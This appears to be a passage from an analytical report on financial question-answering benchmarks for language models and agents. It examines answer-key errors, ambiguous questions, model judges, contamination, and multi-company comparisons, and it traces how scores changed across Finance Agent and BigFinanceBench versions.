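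Similar audits of newer tests have found anything from a few slips to serious faults. The Substack post *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, by theagenticanalyst, reports wrong answers to 2.2% of *FinRetrieval*'s questions, mostly careless errors such as transposed digits. It also reports problems in 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions, including a calculation in which a fund's managers received more than the fund had earned. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revision of a general test on long documents, changed 106 of 1,082 items. One of these had asked for Amcor's 2020 interest coverage with a Best Buy 10-K attached, and the recorded answer was Best Buy's figure for 2023. The paper reports that figures copied from a neighbouring row were the hardest errors to spot, because the result looks plausible.

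Some answer keys are incomplete. For *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026) used FinDER, a set of questions on company filings, and had to supply answers where its makers had recorded none.

### One question, two right answers

An ambiguous question is harder to fix than a typing mistake, because the recorded answer may be one of several correct answers. In *FinInteract*, Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) collected 173 ambiguous questions, 53 in English and 120 in Chinese. One asks for Meta's operating income, which in 2023 was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for Family of Apps, the division that includes Facebook and Instagram. For each question, they recorded a default reading, which they expected a non-expert to assume, and an intended reading, which a short note makes clear.

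Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the relevant material without the clarifying note and marked its answers against both the default and the intended readings. It matched the default reading 37.0% of the time and the intended reading 12.1% of the time. A benchmark that used the default as its only reference answer would therefore have given GPT-4o about three times the score. The model could read the figures well enough, since it scored 93% with the note. Letting models ask for the missing detail helped less than one might expect, and none of the five models also tested with the note scored above 28.9% that way.

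Annotators who write answer keys often make the same assumption. When they saw only the question and the passage, they recorded the default reading as the right answer 66% of the time.

The 12.1% doesn't estimate how often models misread ordinary questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and a filter then tried each one ten times without the note and discarded it if two or more attempts gave the intended answer. This left only questions whose intended reading models usually miss. Some of the defaults are also odd. Most analysts would take an unqualified question about Meta's operating income to mean the whole company, but *FinInteract* labels that reading as the intended one, not the default. The double marking does show that a key with one answer gives the same mark to a model that understood the choice and one that happened to make the same guess as the annotator. FinanceBench's template questions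 mostly avoid this problem, but its stock questions don't.

### How model judges err

Islam and colleagues marked answers by hand, but later studies often use a model as the judge. The judge in *Bad Genius* saw only the tested model's answer and the reference answer. It accepted different wording, equivalent units and harmless rounding, and rejected refusals and answers that left out something essential. These rules are sensible, but a judge that never sees the filing can't check the reference answer against it, even when that answer is disputable, like the one on American Water Works' working capital.

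Converting a judge's marks to percentages can also distort results. In the 2024 fine-tuning study, people and an automatic judge marked the same answers to 41 questions. The weakest system scored 37% with people and 44% with the judge, and the strongest scored 85% and 77%. The judge gave marks from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to percentages by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A relevant answer with errors earned a 3, which became 50%, whereas a person would have given it nothing. A fully correct answer marked 4 became 75%. The conversion pulled every system's score towards the middle and shrank the gap between best and worst from 48 points to 33.

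*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a judge's verdicts to check its answer key. Before the main test, it ran some of the models and reviewed every answer that the judge had marked wrong. It then revised 67 reference answers because they were incomplete and another 15 because the source didn't support them. Human answers were 82.8% accurate against the corrected key. The procedure is good, but it finds a mistake only where a model disagreed with the annotator, so an error stays in the key if both misread the same table.

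Programs that check answers without calling a model can miss many of the wrong ones. Tesseract Academy tested one such program on the hand-marked answers of 2023, and it caught 57.4% of the wrong answers. It caught only 3.6% when it checked against the whole filing, probably because a 10-K contains so many numbers that almost any figure matches one of them.

### Questions that have been public since 2023

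Because Patronus AI published the answers along with the 150 questions, any model trained on web text since November 2023 may have seen them, and part of its score could be memory. An agent with web access could also come across the answers during the test. (Forecasting tests have a related problem, look-ahead bias, when the model already knows the outcome.)

There is little sign that models have memorized the whole set. GPT-5.4 wouldn't have missed a quarter of the questions if it had, though it may have remembered a few. In the 2024 fine-tuning study, researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 100 of the open questions. It scored 59% on the 41 it hadn't seen and 55% on all 141, so training on the questions gave it no visible advantage. But it had only one modest training run and was given passages from the filings in its prompt. A much larger model that had seen the answers many times during training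 might behave differently. Running the questions closed-book again would help check for memorization. GPT-4-Turbo got 9% that way in 2023, and a score of 50% from a current model would be hard to explain without memorization.

Developers' familiarity with the questions is probably the bigger problem. Teams have been adjusting their systems against the same 150 items for three years, and the tuned harness in *Bad Genius* shows how little adjustment it takes to raise a score. VectifyAI reports that its first version scored 38.0%, against 98.7% for Mafin 2.5. Some of that gain must come from real engineering, but measuring how much would require questions the developers hadn't seen. The 10,081 unpublished questions in the full FinanceBench would work if an independent group ran the tests under licence.

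### Do the rankings survive?

Wrong reference answers can distort scores without changing the order of the models, because every model is graded against the same key. Suppose 7% of the reference answers are wrong, about the share that Tang and colleagues corrected, and no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right 90% of the time would then score 83.7%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 74.4%.

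Two experts reviewed a tenth of the items in *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a multilingual test of finding evidence in financial reports. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, and scores on the reviewed items changed by at most 1.4 points. In the 2024 study, the automatic judge ranked all five systems in the same order as the human graders, but the gaps between the systems' scores all differed.

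The audit of the older sets gives less reason to trust their scores. On CodeFinQA, V3 led R1 by seven questions out of 795 before the corrections, and R1 led by 16 afterwards. Both leads are small enough that chance may have played a part. On FinanceMath, R1's lead grew from 25 questions out of 200 to 48, which is harder to attribute to chance. The old version had hidden about half of the reasoning model's advantage. Errors in an answer key lower stronger models' scores more, because a model that works out the right answer loses a point it deserved, while a model that would have been wrong anyway loses nothing.

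Rankings are most fragile at the top, where models' scores are close. In *FINESSE-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 were within three points on each of three established public sets, and GPT-5.4 led on only one, by a tenth of a point. On three other tests in the study, GPT-5.2 led by 14 to 19 points.

Even smaller changes can alter harness rankings. Zhu and colleagues added a line of metadata to every search result describing a ten-line shift in the passage's boundaries, but left the text unchanged. Every harness scored lower. One that had been 0.9 points ahead of the untuned harness fell 0.4 points behind it. Neither difference was statistically reliable, and a lead of that size on FinanceBench is no reason to choose one system over another.

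## What happens when a question spans several years or companies?

Each FinanceBench question concerns a single company, so a model can usually answer it without checking whether two figures are comparable. An analyst who compares a company with its rivals or its own past (stage 4) has to check this first, and often the figures aren't comparable.

### Why two figures may not be comparable

The chip maker NVIDIA ends its financial year in late January and names it after the year in which it ends. Its "fiscal 2024" ended on January 28, 2024, so it mostly covers calendar 2023. Anyone comparing NVIDIA's growth in 2023 with that of a company that uses the calendar year has two candidates (revenue in millions of dollars):

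| Reading of "2023" | Revenue | Year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year NVIDIA calls 2023 (to January 29, 2023) | 26,974 | 26,914 | 0.2% |
| The year closest to calendar 2023 (to January 28, 2024) | 60,922 | 26,974 | 126% |

The second row belongs beside the rival's figure, but a model that searches for "NVIDIA 2023" will probably find the first.

The same ratio can also be defined in different ways. Discover Financial Services, a credit card lender, had liabilities of $136.7 billion and equity of $14.8 billion at the end of 2023. Dividing liabilities by equity gives a debt-to-equity ratio of 9.2, up from 8.2 a year earlier. But most of those liabilities are customers' deposits, and counting only borrowings gives about 1.4 in both years. If one lender's ratio is listed as 9.2 and another's as 1.4, the difference may come only from the formulas.

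Companies also restate earlier figures. Suppose Dunmore Pumps, an invented company, sells a large division in 2026 and earns revenue of $187 million from the rest. Its 2026 10-K would normally leave the division out of the 2025 revenue figure as well, which might cut it from $200 million to $170 million. Revenue then grew by 10% on the restated figures, but a model that took the 2025 figure from the 2025 10-K would report a fall of 6.5%.

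### Comparisons with the pages supplied

The NVIDIA and Discover accounts come from questions in *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft team's set of 565 questions on 45 10-Ks and 10-Qs from 29 companies. Three specialists in financial analysis wrote the questions, and two more experts helped review them. Of these, 220 cover comparisons and trends, 188 cover ratios, 85 cover risk factors, and 72 are "analyst insights", which ask for a conclusion from several figures.

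The model gets the pages that the experts used, about five passages per question. One question compares the deposits of Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon on June 30, 2024, and comes with both balance sheets. Both banks report on that date, so the model doesn't have to reconcile different reporting dates.

Other questions involve choices that the reference answer makes without stating them. One is how NVIDIA's interest coverage (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. The recorded answer is a rise from 16.1 to 128.3. But NVIDIA's 2023 operating income was reduced by a $1,353 million charge for a failed acquisition. An analyst might add it back, as with Dunmore's factory closure, and get 21.3 instead of 16.1. According to the reference answer for Discover, the rise from 8.2 to 9.2 is a sign of greater risk, but that hardly follows if debt means borrowings.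 Ben Yoash and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have more than one correct calculation.

GPT-4o scores each answer five times, giving 0, 1 or 2 each time, and the total determines the final mark. A total of 6 earns full marks, so one 2 and four 1s are enough. The team compared GPT-4o's marks with those of experts on 124 answers to questions on which automated judges had disagreed. The experts agreed with about 90% of its full marks, and it gave full marks to 80% of the answers they considered fully correct. The choice of questions made the test harder, but the team also set the thresholds using the same answers, which inflates the agreement.

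GPT-4o got 69% of the questions fully right, Meta's Llama 3.3 got 65%, and the weakest of the seven models got 46%. Nearly all the models did well on risk factors, and most did worst on analyst insights. Comparisons were about as hard as ratios, which is plausible when someone has already put the two balance sheets side by side, usually in a text of a few thousand tokens.

### How far accuracy falls

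Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, found a much larger penalty for comparison. They built 7,500 questions from 2,472 filings that 43 companies made between 2020 and 2025, with 2,500 questions of each type:

- Detail and reasoning questions concern one passage of one filing.
- Enterprise comparison questions concern two companies in the same year. One asks how Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, and Veracyte, which makes medical tests, described the pandemic in their risk factors. (Eagle warned that it could do serious harm, and Veracyte reported that it already had.)
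- Longitudinal tracking questions follow one company over several years. One asks how the products of Agilysys, a hotel software company, changed between two annual reports.

DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions. For the first type, it worked from a single passage, with instructions that varied by form, such as to ask about ratios for a 10-K or the effect of an event for an 8-K. For the other two, it first summarised each company's section for each year, then wrote questions from the summaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a second model, Qwen3-235B, checked every question and answer, and the team discarded any that either model flagged. People reviewed the rest, recalculated the numbers, and repeated the process until each type had 2,500 questions.

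This procedure removed some of the difficulty of real comparisons. The model was instructed to ask only about topics on which both companies had disclosed something, whereas analysts often find that one company doesn't publish the relevant figure. Jiang and colleagues also meant to pair companies from the same sector, so Eagle and Veracyte are an odd example.

The year labels in some questions differ from the companies' own fiscal years. Eagle's May 2021 filing covers the year to March 2021, which Eagle calls fiscal 2021, but it is labeled 2020 in the question. The Agilysys question also labels each report one year earlier than the company does. The labels seem to depend on the filing date, though this probably had little effect on the models' performance, since they were given the right passages.

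Three language models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) judged each answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or failed (off-topic or empty). Jiang and colleagues weighted the judges' verdicts to match human graders as closely as possible, and reached 89% to 90% agreement. The scores below count only fully correct answers, and every model tested received the passages containing the evidence.

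| Share correct (%) | One passage | Two companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Fin-R1, a small finance-tuned model | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Average of all 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

On average, accuracy fell by 18.6 points when a question involved two companies and by 14.4 points when it involved several years. (The paper's abstract attaches these two figures to the wrong tasks.)

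Models varied sharply around the average. GPT-5's score didn't fall at all. Web search probably doesn't explain this, since GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it. Fin-R1 was the best model on single passages but did very poorly on comparisons.

Longer inputs, rather than the comparisons themselves, probably explain part of the fall. A single-passage question came with about 800 words of text on average, a two-company question with about 43,700 and a tracking question with about 35,700. DeepSeek-V3 gave off-topic or empty answers to 1,517 of the 2,500 two-company questions, which looks more like trouble with long inputs than a bad comparison. Jiang and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects because they didn't put any single-passage questions inside 40,000 words of other text.

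GPT-4.1's errors are better evidence that comparison itself is hard, because it rarely failed to answer. It gave incorrect answers to 379 of the single-passage questions, 584 of the tracking questions and 812 of the two-company questions. (Many of its other answers were partial, which helps explain the low scores even on single passages.)

The published mistakes are ones that a lookup question can't produce. One answer attributed another company's improved cash position to Cadiz, a water company. Another gave the right revenue shares, 70% and 65%, but swapped the years, so it reported a fall as a rise. On tracking questions, about 35% of the errors came from misreading the question, often by summarising each year instead of describing the trend.

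### Finding the right company and year

GPT-5 lost its advantage when the models had to search for the evidence. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 500 questions of each type, giving it five retrieved passages per question, and tried several search methods. Its best scores were 26.2% on questions about a single passage, 10.8% on those about two companies and 18.8% on those about several years. For 57.6% of the questions about more than one company, the search missed at least one of the companies, so the model lacked the evidence to compare them.

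The best search method depended on the question. Keyword search found evidence from the right year for 94.3% of the tracking questions, compared with 74.7% for embeddings trained on financial text. But those embeddings found evidence on several companies 23.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for keyword search, presumably because competitors describe the same thing in different words.

*SEC-QA* (Lai, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) had already examined why search mixes up filings from different years. Its question generator draws on a database of ten financial measures for 18 large companies from 2010 to 2023, with each value linked to the filing it came from. A program picks companies, measures and periods and puts them into templates. The team can run it again on new filings to get questions that are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data.

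The templates can ask for the same figure over several years, such as Intel's revenue growth over five years. They can also require an intermediate step, such as identifying the five most valuable companies before looking up their share prices. Lai and colleagues first tested GPT-4 on simpler questions, accepting any answer within 1% of the reference.

| System | Figure printed in a filing | Figure to be calculated |
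|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 55.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 writes code that searches all pages | 31.6% | 37.5% |
| The same, but the code first selects filings by company and year | 89.5% | 33.3% |

When the answer was a figure printed in a filing, most of the improvement came from selecting the right filing. Companies repeat long passages word for word from one year's report to the next, so semantic search returns pages from the wrong years.

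Selecting the filing didn't help with calculated figures such as revenue per employee. There were only 24 of these questions, and the two code-writing systems differed by one answer. Lai and colleagues traced many errors to definitions. GPT-4 would split total debt into parts and then find that a company didn't report one of them, or it would count long-term debt twice by also entering it as leases. They report that ordinary retrieval systematically failed on questions that span several filings, and that writing code raised accuracy.

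Later benchmarks have built on this design. *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (2025) reuses SEC-QA's multi-document templates for 1,595 questions, which systems answer by searching S&P 500 companies' filings from 2001 to 2025. *HC-RAG* (2026) introduces 2,327 questions on 179 10-Ks, with separate groups for comparisons across years, companies and both, so researchers can see which kind of comparison a system fails at.

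### Questions as analysts type them

SEC-QA's templates normally name the company and the measure, but the questions people ask at work are less precise. *FinDER* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) took its questions from a service used by hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and investment bankers. A typical one is "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue". The model has to recognise MS as Morgan Stanley and CAGR as compound annual growth rate, and decide how many years count as recent.

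An investment bank analyst and an accountant found the evidence in each company's latest 10-K and wrote the answers. The set has 5,703 questions on 490 companies. About 90% of the questions contain at least three jargon terms or abbreviations, by GPT-4o-mini's count.

When experts spelled out the shorthand in 500 of the questions, the precision of the best search model rose from 25.7 to 33.9. The shorthand made search worse, but search was poor even with clear wording. Poor search also led to worse answers. A model judge rated how closely each answer agreed with the reference, from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's o1 averaged 10 with no documents, 33 with retrieved passages and 68 with the right section of the filing.

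FinDER does little to test comparison, despite the example about growth. Choi and colleagues started with 7,000 questions and dropped any that the company's own 10-K couldn't answer, which probably removed most comparisons with rivals. About 85% of the remaining questions need no calculation. Mansouri and colleagues judged the 990 questions in the financials category the most suitable for testing financial analysis, and noted that the evidence is mostly text rather than tables.

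### What the question writers still supply

| Test | Documents | Wording of the question |
|---|---|---|
| SECQUE | The relevant pages | Usually names the company, measure and period |
| Fin-RATE, main test | The relevant passages | Names the companies and years |
| SEC-QA | A closed collection on 18 companies | Usually names the company and measure; may omit the year |
| FinDER | The latest 10-Ks of 490 companies | Shorthand, often with no period |

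None of these tests has the model search the SEC's database or the open web, as tests of agents do. FinDER's questions come closest to the way analysts ask them, but it relies on one annual report per company. Fin-RATE and SECQUE also come with the companies to compare already chosen, and that choice can determine whether a company looks cheap or expensive.

Some newer question sets restore part of the difficulty of working across years or companies. Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering*, collected 999 questions on 24 large European and US banks, where the figure for 2022 may have to come from the 2023 report. But each question is about one number from one bank, so users have to make any comparisons themselves. *FINSKILLOPS* (2026) includes 114 questions written to require matching periods and telling similar entities apart, of which 104 are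 about two car brands, Zeekr and Lotus.

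## How well do agents answer when they must find the filings themselves?

In SEC-QA and FinDER, the model searches a collection of filings that researchers put together beforehand, whereas an analyst starts with all of EDGAR and the open web. Vals AI, a start-up that evaluates language models, gave agents the analyst's starting point in *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Nashold and colleagues, 2025). The agents received 537 questions, the current date and a set of tools, but no documents.

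### Nine categories and four tools

Finance professionals with at least two or three years' experience at firms such as Goldman Sachs and J.P. Morgan wrote the questions. For each, they recorded the answer, the documents needed and the solution steps, and a second expert checked the calculations. The writers focused on documents published in 2024 or later, because most models of the time had finished training before then.

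| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative retrieval | 102 | Salesforce's revenue for the quarter ended December 31, 2024 |
| Qualitative retrieval | 97 | Microsoft's products and business model |
| Numerical reasoning | 83 | The cloud business's share of Amazon's revenue, 2021–2024 |
| Beat or miss | 69 | Lam Research's quarterly revenue in 2024 against management's own forecasts |
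| Financial modeling | 47 | How much Amazon could spend on acquisitions |
| Adjustments | 43 | The insurer Lemonade's adjusted EBITDA for 2024 |
| Market analysis | 34 | Revenue growth of five large technology companies compared |
| Trends | 33 | The region where Airbnb's revenue grew most |
| Complex retrieval | 29 | Viking Therapeutics' latest capital raise |

Some categories go beyond the extracting and comparing (stages 2 and 4) that FinanceBench tests. Adjustments questions belong to stage 3, and a "beat or miss" question requires the agent to match a forecast in one quarter's filing with the result in the next. The Salesforce example is flawed because the company's quarters end in January, April, July and October, so no filing reports a quarter ended December 31. An agent has to guess that the question means the quarter ended January 31, 2025.

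The agent has four tools:

- Google search, which returns up to ten titles, links and snippets.
- EDGAR search, which takes keywords, form types and dates and returns a list of matching filings without their text.
- A page reader, which downloads a web page and saves its text under a name.
- A retrieval tool, which puts all or part of a saved text into a separate prompt, sends that to the same model and returns the reply.

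The last two let the agent query a long 10-K without putting the whole filing in its own prompt. There is no calculator, so the model does its own arithmetic.

GPT-4o split each expert answer into separate checks, which the researchers then reviewed. One question asks how gross profit per vehicle at Carvana, a used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. The expert answered that it rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year, because of greater efficiency and new products such as fees for arranging loans. That became five checks: the two figures, the growth rate and the two reasons. A response fails a further check if it contradicts the expert's answer. It must pass every check, which is strict because the question doesn't ask for reasons.

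Bigeard and colleagues reported class-balanced accuracy, the plain average of the nine categories' scores, because easy retrieval questions are over-represented. Under this average, one complex retrieval question counts three and a half times as much as one quantitative retrieval question. To limit contamination, Vals AI published only 50 of the 537 questions, offered 150 to researchers on request and kept the other 337 private. The 2025 paper's scores cover all the questions, and the later leaderboards cover only the private ones.

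### How much could Amazon spend?

One of the financial modeling questions asks for Amazon's "M&A firepower" at the end of 2024, meaning how much it could spend on buying other companies. The question counts cash, short-term investments and "up to 2x GAAP EBITDA leverage", and wants the answer to the nearest billion. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Amazon's 10-K for 2024 has the inputs, in billions of dollars:

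1. Cash of 78.8 plus marketable securities of 22.4 makes 101.2.
2. Operating income of 68.6 plus depreciation and amortization of 52.8 gives an EBITDA of 121.4.
3. Borrowing twice that raises 242.8.
4. The total is 344.

None of this is hard once the agent has found the filing, but other analysts could reach other totals from the same pages.

| Convention | EBITDA | New borrowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
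| As above | 121.4 | 242.8 | 344 |
| EBITDA built up from net income | 123.7 | 247.4 | 349 |
| Existing long-term debt of 52.6 counts towards the limit | 121.4 | 190.2 | 291 |
| Pay in shares added back to EBITDA | 143.4 | 286.8 | 388 |

The second row is higher mainly because net income includes the interest that Amazon earned on its cash. The word "GAAP" presumably rules out the last row, although EBITDA is not a GAAP measure. The third row is harder to rule out. Lenders normally use "leverage" for a company's total debt, so a careful banker might well subtract what Amazon already owes and answer $291 billion, but the wording of the question suggests simply adding twice EBITDA. With a single reference answer, one of these two interpretations has to be marked wrong. Because answers are rounded to the nearest billion, even the $5 billion gap between the first two rows matters.

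### The 2025 results

OpenAI's o3 had the highest class-balanced accuracy of the 22 models, 46.8%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 45.9%. Claude answered a slightly larger share of all questions correctly, 52.0% against 51.4% for o3. The weakest models scored below 3%.

The better models usually searched more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 12 turns per question on average, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took 3.5 and often tried to retrieve documents it had never saved. But more searching alone didn't help GPT-4o Mini, which made about 25 tool calls per question, more than any other model examined closely. It kept repeating failed calls and scored 10.8%.

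The experts took 16.8 minutes and cost $25.66 per question, while o3 took 3.1 minutes and cost $3.79. Bigeard and colleagues described a substantial accuracy gap between AI and human experts, but they didn't measure one, because they used the experts' own answers as the answer key and so had no score for the experts. The cost comparison also leaves out the time someone would need to find o3's mistakes, which it made on about half the questions.

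### Version 1.1 and version 2

Vals AI has revised the test three times since. *Finance Agent v1.1* describes the first revision, from early 2026. The data company AfterQuery had finance experts check the questions, and the revision replaced relative dates such as "last three quarters" with absolute ones. The Salesforce question did not change. The team also replaced the web search service, told models not to round mid-calculation, and had GPT-5.2 judge each answer three times and take the majority verdict. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 64.37%.

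The second revision was nearly a new test. According to Vals AI's *News*, version 2 came out on May 12, 2026.

| | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 537 | 927 |
| Public / available to others / private | 50 / 150 / 337 | 27 / 450 / 450 |
| Intended level | Entry-level analyst | Investment banking analyst in the second or third year |
| Tools | Four | Six, with a calculator and a share-price history added |
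| Credit for a question | All or nothing | Partial, unless a key check fails |
| Judge | One model | Three models |

Version 2 also dropped most of the retrieval categories in favor of groups such as comparables (valuing a company by its rivals' multiples) and precedents (valuing it by the prices paid in past takeovers). Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) explains the new scoring. Each check has a weight, and some checks are "dealbreakers". If the answer fails any dealbreaker, it scores zero. Otherwise:

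score = weight of the checks passed / weight of all the checks

Suppose a question about Dunmore Pumps has three checks: the value of $24 a share (a dealbreaker with weight 5), the multiple of 16 (weight 3) and the dependence on one customer (weight 2). An answer that gives the first two but omits the customer scores 80%. An answer that values the share at $23 scores zero, even if it passes the other two checks. Under a second measure, all-pass, an answer gets credit only if it passes every check. On version 2 the best partial-credit score was 65.40% and the best all-pass score was 55.79%.

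The designers wanted each question to have one unambiguous answer but also to depend on conventions that the question doesn't state, and these aims are in tension. One question asks whether the health insurer Centene owed its policyholders a rebate in 2025 or 2020 and, if not, in which year it came closer to owing one. US insurers owe rebates when they spend less than 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the plan. In a response that passed every check, the agent divided medical costs by premium revenue, got 91.9% for 2025 and 86.2% for 2020, and concluded that Centene owed nothing but came closer in 2020.

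If an agent divides by premium plus service revenue, the 2020 ratio falls to 83.1%, below the stricter limit. The law also applies the limits to each plan, not to the company as a whole. According to the same response, Centene had recorded $294 million at the end of 2025 and $238 million at the end of 2020 for plans that had fallen short. Strictly, "yes" is a defensible answer, but an agent that gave it would probably have scored zero.

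Scores on version 2 are lower for tasks closer to valuation. The table gives the best score on two dates for seven of version 2's nine categories. The August figures come from *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a page by the vendor AllMind.

| Category | August 19, 2026 | October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Earnings analysis | 79.1% | 84.8% |
| Disclosure analysis | 71.3% | 74.5% |
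| Adjustments | 56.3% | 60.5% |
| Comparables | 50.3% | 52.0% |
| Precedents | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Financial modeling | 34.5% | 34.5% |

Scores on precedents questions rose 13 points in ten weeks, while financial modeling scores didn't change. On one modeling question that required a discounted cash flow valuation, GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns and came close to the target numbers, but it scored zero on most checks because its answers fell outside the tolerances. Claude Opus 4.7 passed most of the checks in 12 turns. Both had to submit figures and an explanation, whereas other tests require the spreadsheet, memo or report itself.

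### Version 2.1 and the leaderboard of November 2026

Vals AI has since replaced version 2 with version 2.1. Of the 24 models in both version 2's final table and the top 38 on version 2.1, 23 scored higher on the newer version. The average gain was 6.9 points. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 58.59% to 67.85%, although it used slightly fewer tokens per question. Since the models were the same and mostly did no more work, the most likely causes are corrected answers, easier questions or more lenient grading.

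The change also reordered the ranking. Meta's Muse Spark Open fell from 3rd place to 28th, partly because new models had been added and partly because its score dropped while nearly all other models' scores rose. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 35th to 12th. Its score rose 12 points, perhaps partly because it used almost twice as many tokens.

The rows below come from Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, as of November 19, 2026.

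| Rank | Model | Score | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min 0 s |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| 18 | Muse Ember (Meta) | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

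The top nine models score within three points of each other, and the top fifteen within four and a half. If version 2.1 kept 450 test questions, a score near 69% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the order at the top means little. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 0.3 points higher than Inkling 2 Small but costs about 50 times as much per question. On this evidence, a firm with thousands of routine questions would have little reason to pay for Opus 5.5, though the average could hide an advantage on the hardest categories.

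Claude Fable 5.2's 69.47% is 23 points higher than o3's 46.8%, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions, tools, judges and scoring rule have all changed since 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.37% on version 1.1 but 51.51% on version 2, and DeepSeek V4 dropped from 60.39% to 44.08%. These drops are larger than the average gain from version 2 to 2.1, so version 2.1 is probably still harder than version 1.1, and agents have more likely improved by more than 23 points than by less.

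Scores within version 2 are safer to compare because they come from the same questions. GPT-5.5, which Vals AI evaluated in April 2026, scored 51.76%. Gemini 4 Argon led at the end of October with 65.40%, almost 14 points higher.

### Grading the derivation

Finance Agent grades the agent's final response, which can pass even if two errors cancel or the agent takes the right number from an unreliable website. The agent has to list its sources, but nobody checked them in the 2025 study. FinQA's program accuracy was an early attempt to grade the steps as well as the result, though its questions came with the right page.

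*BIGFINANCEBENCH* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests this for open-ended research with 928 tasks. (This is not the Wang of *FinInteract*.) Most of the benchmark's builders work at Rogo, which has its own financial-research agent. Fifty-two finance professionals, mainly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote the tasks and rubrics, and a second expert redid each calculation. The average rubric has 17 yes-or-no criteria worth a total of 39 points.

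For example, one rubric is for a question about Udemy, an online course company. The question asks how fast annual recurring revenue at Udemy's business arm will grow by the third quarter of 2026 if all customers come to renew at the same rate as the large ones and new customers add $25 million.

| Step | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Find recurring revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $527.20 million | 1 |
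| Find the large customers' retention rate | 97% | 3 |
| Multiply the two (2 points for the method, 5 for the result) | $511.38 million | 7 |
| Identify the revenue from new customers | $25 million | 1 |
| Add it (2 for the method, 5 for the result) | $536.38 million | 7 |
| Subtract the starting revenue | $9.18 million | 3 |
| Divide by the starting revenue | 1.74% | 10 |

An agent that gets everything right until the last step, where it wrongly divides by $536.38 million and gets 1.71%, earns 22 of the 32 points. An agent that mistakenly uses the 93% retention rate for all business customers gets a fall of 2.26% and earns about five points. A test that graded only the final answer would give both zero. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 got all 32 points. It found Udemy's 8-K on EDGAR, failed twice to open the company's own pages, reached the press release through the SEC's file directory, and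 ran the calculation in Python.

Agents have web search, EDGAR search, a page reader and a Python sandbox, and can take up to 50 steps. The judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, receive the tool calls, tool outputs, calculations and answer, but not the agent's private reasoning.

| Model | Rubric credit | Right answers | Runs with full marks for sources and definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% | 440 |
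| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% | 368 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% | 444 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% | 282 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% | 181 |

These scores are low partly because a task qualified only if Rogo's agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had failed it. The ten systems tested date from the first half of 2026, and several newer models have beaten GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by a wide margin on version 2 of Finance Agent, so the best agents could probably now score above 58.8%.

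Wang and colleagues didn't publish how often a right answer came with a faulty derivation. Their averages mainly show the opposite problem. All ten models scored higher on rubric credit than on right answers, by 16 points on average, so they often did much of the work and then missed the final number. The best evidence that models also reach right answers through faulty derivations comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave more right answers than Gemini 3 Flash but earned less rubric credit. Claude Opus 4.7 got full marks for sources and definitions 2.4 times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro but had only 1.2 times as many right answers. Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers therefore probably came without a complete derivation. The steps may have been wrong or just not shown, but either way a reviewer would struggle to sign off the number.

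The rubrics also help locate the failures. In runs that had the right sources and definitions, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. Those runs may have been on easier questions, but after adjusting for that, the models still differed by only about five points. Strong models differed from weak ones mostly in how often they got the right sources and definitions, which fits the finding from FinanceBench that search was a large part of the difficulty. Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each failed to submit an answer within the 50-step limit in about a third of runs.

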